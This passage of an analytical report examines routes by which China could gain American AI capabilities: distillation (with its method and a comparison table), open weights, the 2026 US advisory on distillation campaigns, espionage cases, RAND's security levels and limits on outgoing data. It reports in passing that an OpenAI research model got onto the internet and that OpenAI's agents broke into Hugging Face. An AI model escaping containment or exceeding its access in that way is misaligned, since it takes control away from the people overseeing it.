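Starting in 2018, US prosecutors brought a series of cases against Chinese researchers, and Sheehan and Zhuang note that many collapsed on closer examination. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the government. Limiting who can open the most sensitive files is fairer than singling out Chinese researchers, and probably works better, since the same rules can apply to all staff.

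Non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival for a set time, would target the knowledge more directly. If a developer's lead is only a few months, much of what an engineer knows would be out of date after a one-year wait. But California, home to most of the leading American developers, doesn't enforce these clauses, and an American court would struggle to enforce one against someone working in Beijing. The clauses would mainly restrict moves between American companies. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that free movement between companies helped Silicon Valley overtake Boston's technology industry.

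Keeping training methods secret doesn't require judging people by where they come from. It probably helps the leader stay ahead for a while, because rivals have to repeat experiments that a paper would have spared them. But outside researchers can't check or improve secret work, and some scientists will prefer an employer that lets them publish. So far American developers have avoided much of this harm because their Chinese rivals have kept publishing. If the Chinese government restricted papers as well as travel, American laboratories would lose a source of new methods.

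## How are a model's abilities copied without stealing it?

Even if a developer keeps its training methods secret, others can acquire much of what its models can do by using weights it has published, or by buying access to a model and training their own on its answers. Both are much easier than breaking into the company's computers.

### Weights that anyone can download

A company can't recall weights it has published. It also can't add a safeguard to a downloaded copy, see what people ask it or cut off someone who breaks the licence. Licences depend on courts to enforce them, and no Chinese court is likely to enforce an American company's terms against the PLA.

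In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama for military use. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* describes the result, ChatBIT, as a version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama modified to do intelligence work and support operational decisions. Llama's terms prohibited military use and espionage. A Meta director said any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but Daily Maverick (2024) explains that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms because the models were public.

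The case shows that a licence doesn't stop a foreign army's researchers from using a model, but it is weaker evidence that the army gained much. ChatBIT allegedly performed about 90% as well as OpenAI's GPT-4, but a model that small would struggle to match GPT-4 outside a narrow set of tasks. A research paper also doesn't show that anyone put the system into service.

Chinese military researchers now need American open models less, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* calls Moonshot's K3, released in July 2026, the strongest open model, and estimates that it trails the best closed models by at least four months and more likely six. American companies also build on Chinese models. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build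 its Composer 2 agent.

An open model is available to every government, including those with no AI industry. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of just over seven H200 chips, and running the model takes some extra memory. Sixteen H200s are enough. At the price Northwestern Polytechnical University paid, they would cost about $1 million, far less than a fighter aircraft.

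The United States can't close this route by stopping its own companies from publishing weights, because other states could still download Chinese models such as Kimi and DeepSeek. Chinese developers could stop publishing weights too, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba has shown signs of preferring closed releases. If they did, it would hurt third countries more than the PLA, which could still buy from Alibaba.

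### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way for a company to shrink its own models. Quanta Magazine traces it to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, who wanted to condense a cumbersome group of models into one. In that original method, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just from the token the teacher chose. The student adjusts its weights to reduce

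$$L = -\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. If the teacher thinks the capital of Australia is "Canberra" with 90% probability, "Sydney" with 8% and "purple" with almost none, the student learns the right answer and also which mistakes are reasonable.

A company that sells access to a model usually shows customers only the text. A competitor therefore has to use a simpler version:

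1. Write prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as 100,000 programming tasks.
2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers, with the reasoning steps if they are visible.
3. Discard bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time.

In the formula, this replaces the teacher's probabilities with a 1 for the token it wrote and a 0 for all the others. The student gets less information from each token, so it needs more tokens. A competitor can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

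Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family that had learned from R1's answers. The comparison used two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and a set of graduate-level science questions, GPQA.

| Model | Weights in use at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
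| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student does well on MATH, but its scores on AIME and GPQA are less than half of R1's. Distillation works well for passing on methods for familiar kinds of problems, but much less well for fitting a large model's knowledge into a small one. Standard tests can also overstate how well a student works in daily use. Training on the teacher's answers sometimes makes the student worse, and researchers don't fully understand why.

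### Why the student still needs chips

Distillation requires a student model that is already capable enough to learn from the teacher's answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca for about $600 by training a small Llama model on answers from an OpenAI model. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites this as proof that distillation is cheap, though it describes Llama as the teacher when Llama was the student. Elbaum puts the cost of training Llama, which Meta had already paid, at $82,000, so distillation made up less than 1% of the total cost.

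The same is true for larger models. Training a model the size of R1 on 400 billion distilled tokens would take about $9 \times 10^{22}$ operations, by the $6ND$ rule. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations in total, about 45 times as many. A developer without its own base model can download one, but its rivals also have access to that model.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems, is the other large expense. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating these attempts takes most of the compute, and that another model's answers can't replace them. A few good examples from a teacher model can help the student model solve its first problems, but after that it has to learn from its own attempts.

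DeepSeek's V4 is a recent example of how much chips still matter. Lawfare reports that its release was significantly delayed because DeepSeek tried to train it on Huawei chips, failed and went back to Nvidia's. Access to American models' answers would not have solved that problem.

### The American accusation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert estimates that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the price Anthropic later charged for its Fable model, $50 per million output tokens, 400 billion output tokens would cost $20 million, far less than building a leading system from scratch.

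The US government went further on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the government's cybersecurity agency) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

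| Company | Alleged period | Alleged teachers | Models or skills improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | Mainly Claude and GPT | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 family | Step 4 |
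| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 | Not clear |

The agencies concluded that distillation is "the core" of these companies' strategy. They advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts and usage patterns, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share their findings with each other and with cloud companies.

The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, but most of the twelve were released after R1 and V3. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* describes how the two models had already alarmed investors by 27 January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were out by then, but Claude 3.7 came out in February, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September.

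The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. DeepSeek released a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 could have helped with the May version of R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the December version of V3. But the agencies also wrote that the distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released after that, so either the dates or the list must be wrong, whichever versions the agencies meant.

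The list also leaves out OpenAI's reasoning model o1, although OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning steps. Those steps would have been much more useful for building the original R1 than anything from GPT-4o. The models Moonshot allegedly copied from include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download. These mistakes suggest nobody checked the details carefully, but they don't clear DeepSeek or Moonshot.

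The word "core" is also poorly supported. The agencies inferred it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which reflect effort rather than results, and did not estimate how much worse any of the models would have been without distillation. Their claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost was misleading is better supported, although DeepSeek itself had written that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

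### Denials and doubts

In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot denied it and credited its own innovations. Days later, a Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that there was no evidence for such claims and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

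At least one American company has used a Chinese model in this way. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines generated early training data for its Inkling model with Kimi K2.5. That supports the complaint about double standards, but it doesn't answer the accusation, which is about breaking terms of use as well as distilling. The spokesperson also stressed how soon Chinese models follow American ones, implying that there was no time to copy them. But a developer can add distilled data during post-training, shortly before release.

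When the agencies published their advisory in September, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry had not answered the specific allegations and that, as far as anyone knew, the companies had not either.

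Other sceptics accept that Chinese companies distil but doubt it matters so much. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a good starting point and that the large gains come from a company's own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that reinforcement learning could work without any reasoning examples to start from, though less efficiently. Beren adds that American companies pay human experts to write out their reasoning, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, so this isn't a neutral view, but the technical argument is sound.

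The White House's earlier position was more modest. In an April memo, Kratsios wrote that distilled copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

### How much does it contribute?

The best independent estimate is from Epoch AI, which guesses that distillation can let a developer get several times more out of the same compute. That would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage but not remove it. There is little evidence, and some of it comes from American companies that distilled their own models.

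A saving in compute can be converted into time. Suppose the effective compute behind the best models, counting both more chips and better methods, grows by a factor $g$ each year. A developer that needs $s$ times less compute then gains

$$12 \times \frac{\log s}{\log g} \text{ months}$$

With $s = 3$ and $g = 10$, that is about six months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, so on these numbers the gap would be about 13 months without distillation. That estimate is probably too high, because the saving is smaller for broad abilities than for narrow ones, and American developers also distil their own models. Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to these companies' post-training or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

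Elbaum thinks distillation probably explains a large part of China's progress, since Chinese developers lack the chips to discover everything by trial and error. But they also have good methods of their own, published research and rented chips, which could explain the progress too. Moonshot's K3 seems closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage. We would expect this pattern if Moonshot had distilled Fable, but skilled reinforcement learning could also produce it.

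Distillation therefore looks like a useful shortcut that may save developers a few months. If the United States stopped it completely, Chinese developers would probably fall further behind but keep developing models.

### Does it reach the army?

An ability could pass from an American model to a Chinese company's model and from there to the PLA. The evidence for the first step is American accusations, which include detailed counts but come from one side. The evidence for the second is tenders in which PLA units asked for DeepSeek. Nobody has publicly traced a particular ability through both steps, so it isn't possible to say whether the PLA is using abilities that came from Claude or ones DeepSeek developed itself.

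Military researchers' own papers show that they have also distilled American models directly. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents with the Jamestown Foundation in July 2026. One of the papers, according to the Reuters article carried by MyJoyOnline, came from PLA Unit 96941, whose researchers wanted a tool to summarise sensitive military code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, then used those summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. They found no significant difference between the two models' summaries. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that could monitor social media.

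In the papers closest to combat, the National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar with target recognition in a simulated naval operation. Neither paper names an American model as the teacher, and a laboratory can use distillation on its own models. Reports that mention these papers alongside the GPT-3.5 case can give the impression that American chatbots are steering Chinese drones, which the papers do not show.

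The American models in these papers are old or small. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and much better open models were available when the paper that used it came out. The Jamestown study, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), points out that Chinese journals publish work one to two years late and that the researchers have reasons to hide distillation, so current practice may be more advanced. But it also concludes that distilling Western models is "not decisive" for Chinese AI.

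One clear military advantage of distillation is local control. An army can't depend on a foreign company's servers during a war, but it can keep using a student model after the teacher's developer cuts off access. The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. The PLA worries that others will distill its own models, and in January its Army Engineering University published a paper on how to prevent this.

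### What can developers do about it?

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and monitors for misuse. But a distiller's requests often look like ordinary work, because a request to fix some code is the same whether the customer needs the fix or wants to train a model on it. Stricter checks also inconvenience honest customers. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) said that American companies have had mixed success in preventing misuse and have to balance prevention against easy access.

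Hiding a model's reasoning steps is easier, and several developers do it. This denies distillers some of the most valuable training material, but they can still train on the final answers. Altering the answers, as the agencies recommend, could spoil a distiller's data. But it could also give subtly worse answers to a wrongly suspected hospital or engineering firm without its knowledge, so developers would need to be very sure that a user was a distiller.

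Sharing information probably has the fewest disadvantages, since a campaign that looks small to each company may look suspicious when they compare records. However, Lambert thinks stopping distillation entirely would be almost impossible and that limiting chip sales would do far more.

The US government could also punish distillers. Its officials threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies in July, and MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that Beijing has promised to retaliate. The Chinese commerce ministry noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. Sanctions could make future distillation less profitable, but they can't undo the release of weights that are already public.

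The most effective defence is to limit who can use the strongest models, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query. Elbaum proposes that the US military get exclusive use of important new models before their public release, and that the government compensate developers for lost sales. An executive order already provides for early federal access of up to 30 days. If the Pentagon met its own target of putting new models into use within 30 days, it could be using a model by the day of its public release. But this early access would delay the start of a rival's distillation by only a month.

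Longer restrictions would delay rivals more, but developers would lose sales they rely on to pay for the next model, and outside researchers would have to wait longer to look for flaws. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggests that American companies may become wary of showing their best models even without such restrictions, after the government's June export order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models.

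Restricting a model's release also doesn't stop Chinese companies from developing abilities themselves, and the model's own abilities can still leak. Developers often use their strongest private models to train the cheaper ones they sell. A rival that distils the cheaper model then gets some of the private model's abilities without having access to it.

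## What can spies take from AI developers, and can it be guarded?

A rival can't download or distil a model that its developer keeps to itself, but it could steal the weights. Spies could also take the training methods that American companies no longer publish, or find out how far a company has got with a model it hasn't announced.

### Weights, methods and progress

Stolen weights are useful almost immediately. A thief with enough chips to run the model can also do things a paying customer can't, such as retraining it to stop refusing requests. Distillation, which means training another model to imitate the stolen one, works better too, because the thief can see the probabilities the stolen model gives to each possible next word and not just the text it produces.

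The benefit is short-lived, though. Open models are only about four months behind, so a state that stole a newly released model could soon have downloaded a similar one for free. An unreleased model would be worth more, but the thief would still have to steal again to stay up to date.

A state takes longer to benefit from stolen methods, since it still needs chips and skilled people to train a model with them, but the methods stay useful for longer. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier calculation for distillation, a secret method that halves the compute needed for training would move a follower forward by about 3.6 months. It would also help with later models, until the follower found an equally good method itself.

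The difference between weights and methods matters less if a model can do AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, mainly concerns a company that is close to automating its own research. Stealing that company's model would be more like acquiring a research team than a finished product, although the thief would still need chips to run experiments.

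Information about a rival's progress helps a government decide how worried to be. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. They argue that if states expected the winner to gain a decisive military advantage, each would have good reason to spy on the other's project or even attack it. They also think the project's scale would probably make it impossible to keep secret. That is true of the data centres, but not of the model's capabilities. A spy in the right meeting might learn about them months before the model's release, after which anyone can test it and the secret loses its value.

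### The public cases

Leaving aside the unfinished inquiry at Nvidia, the best-known cases involve documents, conversations and business records.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding copied more than two thousand pages from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding was founding an AI company in China and telling investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Each theft count carries up to ten years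 in prison, and each espionage count up to fifteen.

An FBI official called Ding's conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage. The charge covers theft that benefits a foreign government, even if that government didn't ask for it. Trial evidence showed that Ding intended to help two organisations controlled by the Chinese government and had applied to a state talent plan in Shanghai. The verdict doesn't establish that anyone in China used the documents to build anything. Chip designs are of limited use without a factory that can make the chips, though the software would be easier to adapt.

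*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the allegations in the OpenAI case, which has not reached trial. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where executives regularly discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI thinks someone had installed it about two days earlier.

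On 9 October, the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. His trial will begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage, but they allege that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports that they also say a Saudi military official booked one-way flights out of the country for Alfozan's wife and son. The defence replies that the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. OpenAI found no proof that Alfozan took source code or customer data, and TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested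 for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) adds that the company saw no sign of access to model weights. Whoever planted the recorder seems to have wanted to learn OpenAI's plans rather than copy a model.

eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that AI agents run by security researchers at the start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which Cathedral disputes. The internal messages would interest a foreign intelligence agency even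 if it could not reach the models, because employees discuss methods and progress in them.

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked. These were Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Each developer had already shared its model with outsiders, and somebody passed it on.

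The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. The distillation campaigns are some evidence against a theft, because a company that had Claude's weights wouldn't need thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its answers. But an intelligence service might steal a model without sharing it with companies.

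### RAND's five security levels

For its study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in. It also estimated which attackers could use each method. One of the cheaper tools is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. RAND then defined a security level to match each class of attacker.

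| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Joint approval for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
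| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The top two levels differ mainly in how much a state wants the model. The most capable countries can run more than a hundred standard operations a year but reserve their full resources for a handful. Thiergart and colleagues compare one of these full-resource operations to the work of a thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend up to $1 billion over several years and use access their government built up over decades.

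RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This conclusion rests on expert judgement, not testing, and the experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best attackers. Past breaches support the more pessimistic view. RAND's list of victims includes several American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme, whose control systems were not connected to the internet.

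RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that developers will find it much harder to defend themselves if their own country's intelligence services use state power against them. A Chinese developer that wanted to keep its weights from Beijing would therefore need more than good computer security.

### Where developers stand in 2026

Leading developers don't publish which RAND security level they meet. *Security*, an undated talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. If that is still roughly right, a well-run criminal group would struggle to steal a frontier model, but a major intelligence agency probably wouldn't.

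The companies' own statements fit this estimate. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists encrypted weights, joint approval by several people, and compliance with common business security standards among the framework's controls for protecting models. RAND puts encryption in its two lowest levels and joint approval in SL3. The business standards indicate orderly management, but they don't test whether a company could keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

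Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). RAND places hardware-enforced limits of this kind in SL4. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that other software reach a model only through a narrow, closely monitored interface. It also warns that an attacker may be able to work out a model's approximate weights, or details of its design, just by sending the model enough queries.

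OpenAI has since cut off some routes into its training systems. By November 2026 it was training its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It made the change after one of its research models got onto the internet, but it also makes it harder for foreign hackers to break in.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues aims to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, for a company to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. Even if everything goes to plan, for two years or more a capable state could probably steal a frontier model if it made this a top priority.

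Attackers are also getting faster. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a four-day attack on Taiwan's government in July in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 systems and broke into at least 85 accounts. Developers can also use AI to find their own weaknesses, so it is hard to say which side will gain more.

### Why a slow connection protects a large file

One defence works against almost any hacker, however the hacker got in. The time needed to send a model out of a data centre is

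$$t = \frac{8Nb}{r}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $b$ is the number of bytes per weight and $r$ is the speed of the connection in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes into bits. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each is one terabyte. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could send it out in about 22 hours. If the developer limits all outbound traffic to 1 megabit a second, the same theft takes about 93 days.

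*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The developer can therefore limit theft by limiting outgoing data, without predicting which flaw or employee a thief will exploit. If the theft takes 93 days, most of a four-month lead has gone by the time it finishes, and the stolen model will soon be out of date. The delay also gives the developer three months to notice, although RAND says most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

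A thief can steal a model faster by compressing its weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites early work suggesting that compression to about one bit per weight is feasible if the thief retrains the model afterwards to repair the damage. That would cut the 93 days to 12, and the developer would have to make the limit eight times stricter to compensate.

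How strict a limit on outgoing data can be depends on how much text the model has to send. A token is about four characters, or 32 bits, so a connection of 1 megabit a second can carry about 31,000 tokens a second. That is enough for a thousand AI agents inside the company, each writing 30 tokens a second. A public chatbot with a million conversations at the same speed would need about a gigabit a second. A thief who hid stolen data in a tenth of that traffic could send 100 megabits a second and take the model in 22 hours.

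RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have been picturing different systems, since a strict limit suits a model that a company uses internally much better than one it sells to the public. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a compromise for public models, in which the strongest model sends only very short answers to a weaker one, which then writes the full reply for the customer.

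Limits on outbound data do almost nothing to protect methods. Two thousand pages of plain text, about as many as Ding took, come to 6 megabytes at 3,000 characters a page and could be sent in 48 seconds at 1 megabit a second. An engineer can also remember the main idea and leave without any files. RAND concentrated on weights partly for this reason, and because many more people need to know a model's design than need to copy its weights. News of a breakthrough is even harder to contain because it may fit in one sentence.

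A spy can also carry weights out of the building. A memory card the size of a fingernail holds a terabyte, so a developer that slows its network connections to prevent theft also has to control what people bring in and take out.

### What high security costs

Under the SL5 draft, researchers would work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in separate enclaves on that network, where only tested and approved code could run, and critical operations would need two people. Engineers who can now download and try software in minutes would have to wait for a review.

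The limit on outbound data would also make it hard to train one model across several data centres. The sites must keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model itself, and a connection slow enough to stop a thief is too slow for that. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff could carry encrypted drives between sites once a day, but they accept that training across sites may not be feasible.

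OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives some idea of the burden of tighter security, although the company was mainly trying to contain its own models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

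If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 20% security overhead sets a developer back by about a month, or a quarter of a four-month lead. On speed alone, the overhead would be justified only if it cut the chance of losing the whole lead by at least 25 percentage points. But a developer also has other reasons to protect a dangerous model, such as keeping it away from terrorists.

Complete isolation would also cost a company sales, because an isolated model can't serve customers over the internet. RAND doesn't require complete isolation for the copies that customers use, and says that protecting those copies to SL5 will take more research. A company could keep its strongest model for internal work and sell weaker ones, but it would earn less from its most expensive training runs.

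Tight security also leaves fewer people able to check a developer's work. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart and colleagues would allow research into a model's internal workings only inside the enclaves, so an outside scientist who wanted to look for hidden dangers would first have to pass the vetting. Strict vetting would probably also exclude some of the foreign researchers that American laboratories depend on.

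### What it would take from governments

A company can monitor its employees at work, but it can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met foreign spies. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of private vetting as the closest feasible substitute for government clearances, but they are unsure it would be enough. The government could share intelligence, bring developers into classified contracts or create new legal powers to vet their staff.

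Developers also need better chips. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection for a model's memory depends on the server's main processor, so someone who compromises that processor may gain more access than they should. Nvidia and its competitors don't design their commercial protections to withstand physical attack. New hardware features take years to develop, so a government that wants them by 2028 has to press for them now.

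*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) focuses on how a government would find out about a theft and respond to it. It recommends regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by specialists, inspectors stationed inside the companies, and emergency drills. It also calls for strong protection before the most capable models exist, because a government may be able to do little once someone else has the weights. The early-warning system that Emil Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force would help officials learn of breaches sooner but wouldn't prevent them.

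Government security can fail too. Lee describes a group of Chinese hackers that broke into US Department of Energy laboratories in September 2024. The hackers worked for a contractor whose clients included China's security ministry and the PLA. They operated for eight years before the Justice Department seized their web domains in August 2026. A developer that adopted government security standards would be harder to steal from, but spies could still take its model weights.

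An AI developer would also depend more on its own government if officials vetted its researchers and guarded its data centres. The government could then threaten to withdraw that protection in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

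## How much does a state gain from what it obtains?

Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace companies. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) judged it inferior to the American F-22, which had entered service twelve years before the J-20.

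A state can therefore obtain a great deal and still struggle to build the weapon. Whether the same is true of AI depends on whether the state obtains a finished model or only the methods for making one, and on how its armed forces use what it obtains.

### Why weapons became harder to copy

Political scientists have often assumed that followers can catch up easily because they can use the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, think this was true a century ago. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, but it matched the Dreadnought within three to five years. It could use existing industries, such as Krupp's steelworks for armour and its chemical companies for propellant. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the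 two fleets' guns were about equally accurate.

A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, while one of the 2010s had about 300,000. The F-22 also needs 1.7 million lines of code. An error as small as three screws sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. The absorptive capacity needed to copy such a machine includes laboratories, test and production facilities, skilled workers, and experience from earlier projects. Much of this is specific to one kind of weapon, so even a strong civilian industry can't supply it. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't precise enough to produce them. It later bought suitable machines illegally from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine.

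Copying also takes tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully write down, like how to ride a bicycle. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so a spy who recruited one of them would get only a small part of the team's knowledge. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to produce a particular material.

Even the country that invented a technology can lose the knowledge needed to make it. The United States repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Success took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017, six years after production of the F-22 stopped, an American study found that restarting it would cost $10 billion, although the US already had all the drawings.

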